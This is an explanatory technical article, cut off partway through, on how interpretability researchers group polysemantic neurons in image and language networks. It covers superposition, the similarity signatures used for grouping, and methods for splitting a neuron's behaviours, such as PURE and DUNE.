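# Grouping polysemantic neurons by shared function, and what averaging within a group loses

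## Polysemantic neurons, neuron groups and three kinds of average

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces a number, its activation. In the simplest case, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will respond to, so interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. The obvious first step is to collect the inputs that activate a single neuron most and look for what they have in common. This often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore explain groups of neurons that share a function. They often use an average of activations to summarise a group or one of the things a neuron responds to.

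### Neurons, feature maps and directions

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, run the same detectors at every position in the image. Each detector is called a channel, and its activations across all positions form a grid called a feature map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, presents a layer's activations as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and one for the channel. Here, "neuron" means a whole channel together with its feature map, though some papers, including that article, use the word for a single cell of the cube. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has one activation per token rather than a grid of activations.

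The activations of all neurons in a layer, for one input, position or token, make up an activation vector. In a layer of 500 neurons, this vector is a point in a 500-dimensional space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a direction in this space as a linear combination of neurons, with one weight per neuron. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the direction is present in the input. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all the others.

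*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard reason for paying attention to the directions that coincide with neurons, out of infinitely many. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with them. The residual stream of a language model (the running total to which every layer adds its output) has no such step. Transforming all its axes and undoing the transformation in the weights that follow would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes sense to talk about neurons, and neuron groups, mainly in layers with an activation function like ReLU, such as convolutional layers and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of language models.

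### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of input. The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Each of these responses is one behaviour of the neuron.

Olah and colleagues tested whether 4e:55 detects some property that cats and cars share. They used feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it until the neuron fires strongly. The resulting pictures contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element. AISafety.info reasons similarly that if such a neuron detected sleekness, pictures of snakes and ferrets should also activate it. According to the site, experiments on neurons of this sort turned up only cats and cars.

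Whether inputs count as "unrelated" is partly a matter of judgement. Olah and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to dog heads from any angle, and they regard it as a detector of one thing even though the views look different. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that networks may represent concepts for which people have no words, so inputs that look unrelated to a person may be related for the network. They also define polysemanticity more strictly than most. They require that changing the neuron's activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts, whereas much of the literature requires only that two kinds of input activate the neuron strongly.

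Neuron 4e:55 is not an isolated case. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats examples from the penultimate layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, where neuron 1929 responds to lipstick and wild boars, and neuron 696 to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. The problem seems to be worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clean meaning are rare in large language models, although *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) documents some, alongside neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases. The difficulty grows quickly when one tries to follow a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and Olah and colleagues see no way to consider these one by one.

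The most discussed explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout, though Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully satisfactory definition. In a space of *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number at *nearly* right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each of very many features its own direction, provided these directions run across several neurons, and each neuron then takes part in several features. The drawback is interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to fit five features into two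 dimensions. With dense features, the model kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour and as about −0.81 on each of the other two directions. ReLU removes the negative values.

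Something similar may happen in real networks. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network uses one fewer neuron.

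Superposition is still a hypothesis about trained networks in general. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. Barez and colleagues also treat the question as open for large language models, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* argues that the choice of axes in a vector space is arbitrary, so there was never much reason to expect each axis to have one meaning. This seems right for the residual stream but less convincing for layers with ReLU, where the axes are not arbitrary, and the paper grants that activation functions concentrate meaning in single neurons to some extent. The cause of polysemanticity matters for grouping neurons because, if features are fewer than neurons and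 merely lie at an angle to them, a change of axes could in principle recover every feature exactly, and groups would be an indirect substitute. Under superposition, no change of axes can recover every feature exactly.

### The argument for groups

Several neurons in a layer also commonly respond to the same thing, which is the converse of polysemanticity. GoogLeNet has more than one detector for floppy ears, and each responds best to a slightly different droopiness, length and surroundings. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that many channels are often so highly correlated that it is most useful to think of them as one unit. Another example is the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog detectors.

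Together, the two facts are an argument for grouping neurons. For example, a layer might have four neurons. Neuron A responds to cars and cats, B to cars and dogs, C to cars and clocks, and D to fur. The table gives invented activations for five photographs, with one row per neuron and one column per photograph.

| Neuron | Car photo 1 | Car photo 2 | Cat photo | Dog photo | Clock photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
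| A | 8 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

If neuron A is highly active, the input could be a car or a cat. If B and C are also highly active, the simplest explanation is a car, the only thing to which all three respond. A neuron in the next layer could detect cars by adding A, B and C, subtracting 15, and applying ReLU. Both car photos give 21 − 15 = 6, while the sums for the cat, the dog and the clock are 10, 8 and 9, so they give 0. A photo of a cat and a dog in front of a clock would also push the sum over 15, so this method works to the extent that such combinations are rare. Superposition depends on the same sparsity condition.

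Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a comparable code for coloured shapes. Each neuron responds to a few colours or a few shapes, so a single neuron cannot identify a specific colour or shape. Neurons A and B active together indicate green, and D and E together indicate square.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) draw on similar considerations in *NeurFlow*, a method that explains image classifiers using groups of neurons. They hypothesize that a network processes visual features at the level of groups because a single polysemantic neuron is too unreliable. This remains a hypothesis, because the arithmetic above shows only that a later neuron *could* read A, B and C jointly, not that trained networks do so or that they treat the three as equals. A later neuron might weight A far more than C, or subtract D because fur counts against a car. Olah finds it more natural to regard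 the features in his example as directions than to interpret the units one by one. A group is cruder than a direction, since a neuron is either in or out of a group, while a direction has a weight for every neuron. The advantage of groups is mostly convenience, since people can inspect a short list of neurons, look at what activates each of them, and switch them off together.

### Three averages from one table

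The same table helps distinguish three operations that papers all describe as taking the mean. Each column is an activation vector, which lists the activations of the whole layer for one photograph. Each row lists the activations of one neuron across all the photographs.

Building the table for a convolutional network already involves averaging. The network produces a feature map for neuron A and car photo 1, but each cell of the table holds only one number. Suppose the map has four positions with activations 20, 12, 0 and 0. The mean over positions, 8, goes into the cell. This operation is called pooling, and its result measures how strongly one neuron responded to one image overall, wherever in the image the response occurred. Some methods take the maximum over positions instead, which here would be 20. A language model with one column per token doesn't need this step.

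The second average runs across columns. Choose the inputs that show one behaviour, say the two car photos, and average their activation vectors. The result is (7, 6, 8, 0.5), with one entry for each neuron. In symbols, if *X* is the set of inputs that show the behaviour and *a*(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x*, the average is

*r* = (1/|*X*|) Σ *a*(*x*), summed over all *x* in *X*.

This vector describes the typical state of the layer when a car is present. Researchers use such vectors to compare behaviours, and the group vector, which represents a whole group, is usually a mean of this kind. It has an entry for every neuron in the layer, including D, which has nothing to do with cars. In a layer of 500 neurons, the vector for a group of three would still have 500 entries.

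Averaging down a column, over only the neurons in a group, gives a single number per input. For the group A, B and C it is 7 for each car photo, about 3.3 for the cat, 2.7 for the dog and 3 for the clock. This number can be read as a score for how far an input contains whatever the group has in common. However, one very active neuron can raise an ordinary mean without support from the others. Cao and colleagues use a stricter score. They divide each activation by the neuron's highest value anywhere in the dataset, so that a neuron with a large range doesn't dominate, and then take the geometric mean (for three neurons, the cube root of the product). If the five photographs are the whole dataset, the maxima are 9, 8 and 10. Car photo 1 then scores the cube root of 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/10, about 0.78. The cat photo scores 0 because B's activation is zero, whereas the ordinary mean of its three fractions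 is 0.37. The geometric mean suits the argument for groups, which is that only agreement among the members settles what the input is.

Cao and colleagues use all three averages in one method, so "the mean activation of the group" can refer to different quantities even within a single paper. It helps to check whether the mean is taken over positions, inputs or neurons, and whether the result is a number or a vector.

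Researchers usually start by deciding which data about two neurons would count as evidence of a shared function. They then separate each neuron's behaviours, since an average over everything that activates neuron A would blend cars with cats and describe neither. Next they group the behaviours that match, which can put A in one group for cars and another for cats. They compute a vector to summarise each group, though the averaging discards some information. Finally, they test the result, for instance by setting the group's neurons to zero and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising cars but little else.

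## Choosing the evidence that two neurons share a function

Two neurons can share a function in at least three senses. They may respond to the same inputs, be driven by the same earlier neurons, or have the same effect on later neurons. These often occur together, but none guarantees the others, so grouping neurons requires choosing which data to compare. A neuron's signature is the data that represent it in this comparison.

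### What neurons respond to

A common signature is the list of a neuron's activations over a dataset, like one row of the earlier table of five photographs. The usual way to compare two such lists is their correlation:

*ρ*(*i*, *j*) = Σ (*aᵢ*(*x*) − *mᵢ*)(*aⱼ*(*x*) − *mⱼ*) / √[Σ (*aᵢ*(*x*) − *mᵢ*)² × Σ (*aⱼ*(*x*) − *mⱼ*)²]

Here *aᵢ*(*x*) is the activation of neuron *i* for input *x*, *mᵢ* is the neuron's mean activation, and each sum runs over the whole dataset. A correlation of 1 means the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. *Convergent Learning* (2015) used correlations to cluster the neurons of two image networks together, producing 43 to 155 clusters per convolutional layer. Some clusters contained neurons from only one of the networks.

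Correlation depends heavily on the dataset. Neurons A, B and C in the earlier table all respond to cars, yet A and B correlate at −0.09, A and C at −0.03, and B and C at −0.17, because the neurons in each pair respond differently to the cat, the dog or the clock. If we add ten photographs that activate none of the neurons, the three correlations rise to between 0.41 and 0.49, although the neurons haven't changed. In both datasets, B's closest match is the fur detector D, since both respond strongly to the dog. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) lists this dependence among the drawbacks of activation statistics. It adds that slight changes to the weights can shift the statistics, especially for inputs near a neuron's activation threshold.

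Another option is to compare only the inputs that activate each neuron most. If *Tᵢ* is the set of the top *k* inputs for neuron *i*, the overlap is

*J*(*i*, *j*) = |*Tᵢ* ∩ *Tⱼ*| / |*Tᵢ* ∪ *Tⱼ*|,

the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either. This is practical for large networks, because hashing can find neurons with similar lists without comparing every pair. It also ignores everything below the top *k*. Two detectors for floppy ears might correlate strongly over a whole dataset while their top 200 images have nothing in common, because one prefers long ears and the other short ones.

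The opposite error occurs when different things appear in the same photographs. A car detector and a road detector can have almost the same top images, although one responds to the car and the other to the tarmac beneath it. We can tell them apart with their feature maps by dividing the number of positions where both neurons are active by the number where at least one is. This ratio will be low for the car and road detectors. However, we are still comparing whole neurons, so we cannot group 4e:55 with cat detectors for some images and car detectors for others.

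Researchers can also describe each neuron in words and compare the descriptions. A language model can turn two descriptions into vectors *tᵢ* and *tⱼ*, whose cosine similarity, (*tᵢ* · *tⱼ*) / (|*tᵢ*| |*tⱼ*|), is close to 1 if the descriptions have similar meanings. Two neurons both described as "dog" would match perfectly, even if one responds to heads and the other to tails and their feature maps barely overlap. Two neurons with nearly identical activations could also get different descriptions, such as "hubcap" and "tyre".

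Much depends on how the neurons' descriptions are produced. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, which collects the images that activate a neuron above a threshold and crops each one to the region that affects the neuron most. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then finds the five captions in a large collection that are closest to each crop. Each word's score is the confidence of the best-matching caption that contains it, averaged over the images.

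One neuron studied with FALCON responds to komondors, white dogs with corded coats. The best-scoring words for it were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), ahead of "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". FALCON discards the top two because they also fit images that resemble the ones that activate the neuron strongly but activate it only weakly. If those words were kept, the neuron's description would look much like that of any other neuron for white dogs.

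### Incoming and outgoing weights

Weights allow a comparison without any dataset. If *wᵢ* is the list of weights from the previous layer to neuron *i*, the similarity of two neurons' incoming weights is

cos(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*) = (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*) / (|*wᵢ*| |*wⱼ*|).

Dividing by the lengths makes sense in a ReLU network because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

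Similar incoming weights do not ensure similar activations. Suppose that two neurons receive input from the same five earlier neurons, with weights (2, 2, 2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 15/17, about 0.88. But if the fifth earlier neuron is active on most images and the other four seldom are, the first neuron will fire on most images and the second will rarely fire. Neurons with dissimilar weights can also fire on the same images. One neuron might detect cars through wheel detectors and another through window detectors. They have no inputs in common, so their cosine similarity is 0, yet both fire on nearly every photo of a car. Contribution vectors, whose entries are each weight times the activation it carries for a particular input, show which connections matter in practice and help to separate a neuron's behaviours.

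For outgoing weights the formula is the same, with *wᵢ* replaced by the list of weights from neuron *i* to the next layer. This comparison comes closest to measuring whether two neurons have the same effect. For example, a neuron for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right might both feed a later dog detector equally. Their outgoing weights would match, but they would share no top images, and their correlation would be negative if no photo had dogs facing both ways. Conversely, two fur detectors might fire on the same images while one raises a later dog neuron and the other suppresses a later car neuron.

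The choice of evidence greatly affects which neurons are grouped together. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) clustered the same neurons with eight similarity measures, so any disagreement between the clusters had to come from the measures. Four measures were "upstream", including the covariance of activations, and four were "downstream", including some based on how sensitive the output is to each neuron. The paper compared all 28 pairs of measures for each model, layer and training run, and found a striking difference between the upstream and downstream clusters. Upstream evidence is therefore better for learning what makes a group fire, while predicting the effect of switching the group off requires downstream evidence.

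### Grouping by concept: HINT and FALCON

Two early methods for image networks collect the neurons involved in the same concept instead of comparing neurons in pairs. The methods differ in where the concepts come from.

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) uses concepts chosen beforehand: the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset and broader ones, such as "bird" and "animal", from WordNet, a database of relations between words. For each concept, it finds the positions in a layer's feature maps that matter most to the concept and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activation vectors at these positions from others. Every neuron's score for the concept is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory, which here reflects how much the classifier's output changes when the neuron is added to random subsets of the other neurons. The neurons with the highest scores form the concept's group.

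A neuron can be in several of these groups. In one layer of the image classifier VGG19, neuron 199 contributes to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier also responds to car wheels. Because HINT starts with a list of concepts, it can record that two neurons both contribute to "bird" without implying that they both contribute to "car". But it can't find a group for a concept that is missing from the list.

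The scores carry information about the concepts. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 neurons at a time and used them to locate objects in images. Neurons chosen by Shapley value did better than random neurons and those with the largest classifier weights. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't determine how large a group should be. When they located birds using the top 80% of a layer's neurons instead of the top 10%, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 80.2% in ResNet50 but fell from 66.6% to 64.8% in VGG16. The top 10% was therefore enough in VGG16 but left out much of the relevant information in ResNet50.

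A subtler problem is that the formula uses the absolute value of the change in the classifier's output, so a neuron that counts against "bird" can score as highly as one that counts in favour. Both are useful for recognising birds, but it would be odd to say that they share a function.

FALCON does not need a list of concepts. Its evidence that neurons share a function is that they activate together on similar images. For each image, it records which neurons exceed a fixed activation threshold and treats that set as a candidate group. It keeps a group if more than ten images activate it and those images have a high enough average similarity, as measured by an outside model, CLIP.

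Kalibhat and colleagues developed FALCON because single neurons explained so little. Only about 20% of the neurons in the final layers they studied had more than ten strongly activating images, and many of those still had no theme a person could recognise. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates textual explanations of neurons, found a similar limit in its ResNet18 experiments, where FALCON worked only for layers 2 to 4.

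Pairs of neurons were often clearer than single neurons. In the DINO network, neuron 763 responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater coral plants, and neuron 1927 responds to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activate both show only morel textures. Images that activate both 763 and 1007 show coral reef patterns. This resembles the earlier argument that A, B and C jointly identify a car.

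Neurons can fire together without sharing a function, though. A neuron for red things and a neuron for round things would both fire on tomatoes, and CLIP would give the tomato photos similar embeddings. FALCON's groups are also sensitive to the activation threshold. In the published pseudocode, images count towards the same group only if exactly the same set of neurons exceeds the threshold, so one extra active neuron puts an image in a different group. Cao and colleagues credit both HINT and FALCON with finding neurons that encode the same concept, but note that neither method covers how the groups relate to one another.

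### One score per neuron: NEAT

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, use a much simpler signature for the language model GPT-2 large. They first compute a concept vector *c*. For each of 2,000 example sentences, they average the last layer's output over all tokens, and then they average the results over the sentences. Next they feed *c* into the model as if it were the embedding of a token and record one score for each MLP neuron,

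*s* = *σ*(*w* · *c*),

where *w* is the neuron's incoming weights and *σ* the activation function. GPT-2 large has 36 layers with 5,120 MLP neurons each, so this gives 184,320 numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides them into clusters of similar values.

To find the cluster that matters most for the concept, Kavuri and colleagues zero each neuron in turn and measure how much the log-probabilities of related words change, ignoring the sign. They choose the cluster with the largest average change and switch off all its neurons at once.

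They tested this on short biographies by checking whether the model gave more probability to masculine or feminine words. The intact model was right for 98.4% of the men and 95.1% of the women. Accuracy fell to 63.7% and 40.8% in the result labelled "cluster of 10", and to 16.8% and 9.7% in "cluster of 100". It is unclear whether these labels count clusters or neurons. The method description varies the number of clusters, but the analysis mentions 33 deactivated neurons for "cluster of 33". A count of neurons fits the results better, because accuracy mostly falls as the number rises, whereas using more clusters should make each one smaller and reduce the damage.

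The clusters were much less selective than neurons chosen one by one. When Kavuri and colleagues switched off the 11 neurons with the strongest male bias, accuracy for men fell to 5.0% while accuracy for women rose to 99.2%. They take the cluster results as evidence that the neurons connect gender with pronouns and do not merely store bias. It is unclear how strongly the results support this. A model that had lost all information about gender should still average about 50% across men and women on this test, but the average for "cluster of 100" is 13.3%. Either the model's answers were systematically reversed, or the scoring differed from the published description.

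Some of the lack of selectivity is expected, because the signature scores a neuron only by its response to a single vector. GPT-2 large's residual stream has 1,280 dimensions, and two neurons in a layer get the same score if their incoming weights agree along that vector's direction, however much they differ in the other 1,279. One could respond to royal titles and the other to words for relatives. The score also leaves out the outgoing weights, so a neuron that promotes "he" can be clustered with one that promotes "she".

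### Why a better signature is not enough

Longer signatures avoid this confusion, but they have a different problem with polysemantic neurons. Suppose a quarter of the inputs are cats, a quarter are cars, and half are neither. Neuron Q fires on cats, R on cars, and P on both.

| Neuron | Cat (25%) | Car (25%) | Neither (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |

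The means are 0.5 for P and 0.25 for Q and R. P and Q fire together on a quarter of the inputs, so their covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations, 0.5 and about 0.433, gives a correlation of 0.58. P and R have the same correlation. Q and R never fire together, and their correlation is −0.33.

If a rule links any two neurons that correlate above 0.5, it links P to both Q and R, so a pure cat detector and a pure car detector end up in the same group as P. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes both links and leaves the three neurons separate, so the grouping no longer reflects anything they have in common. If every pair in a group must pass the threshold of 0.5, P can join either Q or R, and the choice is arbitrary.

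The other signatures have the same problem. If we compare the full sets of inputs that activate each neuron, P overlaps by half with both Q and R, while Q and R don't overlap. If Q reads from an earlier cat neuron, R from an earlier car neuron, and P equally from both, the cosine similarities of their incoming weights are 0.71 for P and Q, 0.71 for P and R, and 0 for Q and R. Comparing a single number such as mean activation is even worse, because Q and R look identical and P looks different.

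A different dataset can hide the problem. With 40% cats and 5% cars, P correlates with Q at 0.90 and with R at only 0.25. The rule now puts P with Q in what looks like a clean cat group. This grouping no longer reflects P's response to cars, even though P itself has not changed.

P's signature mixes its two behaviours before any comparison begins. P is similar to both Q and R, but the two similarities come from different inputs. Placing P correctly, in both a cat group and a car group, requires a separate signature for each behaviour.

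## Separating one neuron's behaviours before grouping

Neuron P fires on cats and on cars, so researchers need to sort its inputs into cats and cars before comparing it with other neurons. Because they don't yet know what the neuron responds to, they usually have no labels to sort by and cluster the inputs instead.

Most methods follow roughly the same procedure. Researchers run a dataset through the network, collect inputs that activate the neuron strongly, and represent each one by a vector. A clustering algorithm puts inputs with similar vectors together. The researchers then discard inputs that fit no cluster well, and often very small clusters too. They treat each remaining cluster as one behaviour and represent it by a single vector, usually the mean of its members' vectors.

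### Activation vectors and contribution vectors

The simplest way to represent an input is by the activation vector of neuron P's layer. P's own activation is high for every input in the collection, so only the other neurons in the layer can separate the inputs. Some of them respond to cats and not to cars, but they also respond to everything else in the photograph, including things that have no effect on P.

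A contribution vector leaves such things out. If P has incoming weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ and the previous layer's activations for input *x* are *q*₁(*x*), …, *q*ₙ(*x*), the contribution vector is

*c*(*x*) = (*w*₁*q*₁(*x*), …, *w*ₙ*q*ₙ(*x*)).

Its entries and P's bias add up to P's value before the activation function. Suppose P takes input from four earlier neurons and has a bias of zero. The table gives invented weights and activations for three photographs.

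| Earlier neuron | Weight to P | Cat indoors | Cat on a lawn | Car on a lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounded edges | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

P's activation is 8 for all three inputs. If we compare the earlier neurons' activations, the cat on the lawn is 6 from the other cat but only √18 ≈ 4.2 from the car, so a clustering algorithm would be more likely to group the two inputs with lawns than the two cats. The contribution vectors are (6, 0, 2, 0) for both cats and (0, 6, 2, 0) for the car. The cats are now identical and the car is √72 ≈ 8.5 away, because the zero weight removes the activation caused by grass. Activation vectors from P's own layer would have the same problem with lawns if any neuron there responded to grass.

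Contribution vectors separate inputs by the route through which they reach the neuron, which doesn't always match their meaning. If P recognised some cars by their wheels and others by their windows, the cars would form two clusters. Inputs with different meanings can also end up in the same cluster if an earlier neuron has already mixed them. For example, if P got all its input from a neuron that responded to both cats' eyes and headlights, cats and cars would have identical contribution vectors after scaling to the same length, so no clustering algorithm could tell them apart.

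### Clustering whole-layer activations

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used activation vectors in an early version of the procedure, described in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. They studied the 2,048 feature maps in a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3. They averaged each map and took the 100 images with the highest average activation for a given neuron.

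O'Mahony and colleagues used an agglomerative algorithm only to choose the number of clusters. It starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest pair, and they stopped it when the next merge would have exceeded a distance of 15. They then reclustered the images with k-means, using that number, because its cluster centres make outliers easy to find and remove. They dropped any cluster with fewer than five images. For each remaining cluster, they averaged the activation vectors and divided the mean by its length to get a direction.

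Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images show mainly a net-like pattern. At the threshold of 15, the images formed three clusters, but the net cluster was below the minimum size and was dropped. The final vectors covered only apples and sports, and 52 of the 100 images remained after outliers were removed. Three images are too few to show whether the nets were a chance resemblance or a rarer behaviour of the neuron. O'Mahony and colleagues report that an apple image and a sports image are much further apart than two images of the same kind. However, they measured this after removing the outliers, and discarding the images furthest from each cluster's centre widens almost any gap between clusters.

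The threshold determines what counts as one behaviour. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. Thresholds between about 14 and 17 divide these into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, while higher thresholds leave them in one cluster. Neuron 35's two main clusters, apples and sports, stay separate up to about 28, so a threshold of 20 would have distinguished them without separating divers from coral. A threshold of 15 is finer than the definition of polysemanticity requires, though it may suit someone interested in related behaviours.

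Eight people, three of them experts in the field, judged the results for the first eight neurons. In four questions, they looked for an intruder among images with large projections along a concept vector, and all of them found it every time. In another four, they judged a proposed label for a set of images and agreed with it in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The one exception was a participant who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". This is good evidence that the images with the largest projections along each vector share a theme. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the questionnaire did not compare the results with unsplit neurons or with another way of splitting them. It also covered only the images that fit each vector best, and did not test whether the network uses these vectors.

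### Clustering by route: PURE and neuron embeddings

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, replaced activation vectors with a measure of how much each neuron in the previous layer mattered to the neuron's activation. For earlier neuron *i* and the neuron of interest *k*, the measure is

*Rᵢ* = *qᵢ* × ∂*aₖ*/∂*qᵢ*,

the earlier activation times the rate at which *k*'s activation changes with it. For an active ReLU neuron that reads directly from the previous layer, this rate is the weight, so *R* is the contribution vector. Dreyer and colleagues applied k-means to these vectors for each neuron's 100 top images, with the number of clusters usually set to two. In ResNet50 this separated the lipsticks from the wild boars of neuron 1929. The clusters act as "virtual" neurons. The network itself doesn't change, but a new image can go to the nearest cluster centre.

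To compare this with O'Mahony and colleagues' approach, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured similarity with CLIP. The clusters from *R* were tighter and further apart than those from activation vectors, and almost as good as clusters from DINOv2, another image network, which had the advantage of seeing the cropped images. Activation vectors do worse because they also reflect objects that have nothing to do with why the neuron fires. For example, neuron 1028 in ResNet101 responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its activation vectors also differ because of the aeroplanes or boats in its top images. Because CLIP is separate from the methods being compared, this is a fairer test than measuring each set of clusters in its own space, but Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP only stands in for human judgement.

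Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, applied the same idea to the language model GPT-2 small. A "neuron embedding" is a contribution vector, the entry-by-entry product of a neuron's incoming weights and the vector it receives at the token where it fires. Foote measured the distance between two embeddings as 1 minus their cosine similarity and merged clusters up to a distance of 0.5. The embeddings of one neuron in layer 7 formed six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events.

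Multiplying by the weights made the clusters more distinct. Over all the neurons in the model, the median distance within clusters was 0.21 with the weights and 0.31 without them, and the distance between clusters was 0.73 with them and 0.63 without. However, Foote seems to have measured the first set of distances in the weighted space and the second in the unweighted space. Multiplying by the weights could therefore make clusters look tighter without grouping the right texts together, so the comparison in *PURE* is better evidence for using contributions.

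### Splitting the neuron itself: DUNE

Clusters of inputs describe a neuron's behaviours but give us nothing to switch on or off. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neuron with several subunits, one for each behaviour, whose values add up exactly to the original neuron's value.

DUNE collects single tokens or positions rather than whole images, so one photograph can supply examples of more than one behaviour. It computes the contribution vector for each and divides it by its length, so that clustering depends on which earlier neurons contributed and not on how strongly. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups points in dense regions and leaves points in sparse regions unassigned. It also gives every assigned point a probability of belonging to its cluster. DUNE represents each cluster by an average that gives more weight to members with higher probabilities, again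 scaled to length 1.

The next step divides the neuron's incoming weights. Let *W*ⱼ be the weight from earlier neuron *j*, and let *r*ⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾ be entry *j* of the representative of cluster *c*. A set *S* of clusters wins that earlier neuron if

*ρ* × min |*r*ⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾| over *c* in *S* > max |*r*ⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾| over *c* outside *S*,

where *ρ* is a margin between 0 and 1. With *ρ* = 0.5, for example, even the lowest entry in *S* must be more than twice the highest entry outside it. The subunits in the smallest winning set share *W*ⱼ equally and the others get nothing. If there is no clear winner, all *K* subunits get *W*ⱼ/*K*. Bağcı and colleagues choose *ρ* separately for each neuron by trying 20 values and keeping the one for which each subunit responds most selectively to its own cluster. The bias is split in a similar way.

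For neuron P, the representatives are (0.95, 0, 0.32, 0) for cats and (0, 0.95, 0.32, 0) for cars. The cat subunit gets the whole whisker weight, the car subunit gets the whole wheel weight, and the two share the weight for rounded edges.

| Earlier neuron | P | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rounded edges | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

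For either cat photo, the cat subunit has a value of 7 and the car subunit has a value of 1, which add up to P's value of 8. The addition has to come before the activation function. If one subunit had a value of 5 and the other −3, P's value would be 2, but applying ReLU to each subunit first would give a total of 5. DUNE's subunits can therefore be negative, and most of them are at least slightly active on most inputs.

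#### What an exact sum proves

The exact sum means that replacing the neuron with its subunits doesn't change the network's output, but it doesn't show that the subunits correspond to behaviours. Any set of weight vectors that adds up to P's weights has the same property. For example, if we gave half of every weight to each subunit, both would have a value of 4 for every photo of a cat or a car. The sum would still be 8, but the split wouldn't separate the neuron's response to cats from its response to cars.

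Bağcı and colleagues showed this in a real network with a control that divided each neuron's weights into random groups, ignoring the contribution vectors. The images that most activated the resulting subunits were no more alike than those for the original neurons, with a coherence score of 35.7 against 36.2. DUNE's subunits scored 64.9. The original neurons, the random subunits and DUNE's subunits all reproduce the layer exactly, so evidence that DUNE finds behaviours has to come from measuring what its subunits respond to.

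Even these measures don't identify one correct split, because very different divisions of the weights score about equally well. In a smaller version of the experiment, Bağcı and colleagues fixed *ρ* at the same value for all neurons, and the coherence score stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for every value from 0.05 to 0.95. At one end of this range, a set of subunits is assigned a weight only if its entries are more than 20 times as large as any other set's. At the other end, they need to be only about 5% larger.

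#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

The main alternatives to DUNE are sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. These directions can span many neurons, but the sum usually only approximates the original vector. Transcoders are similar, but they learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

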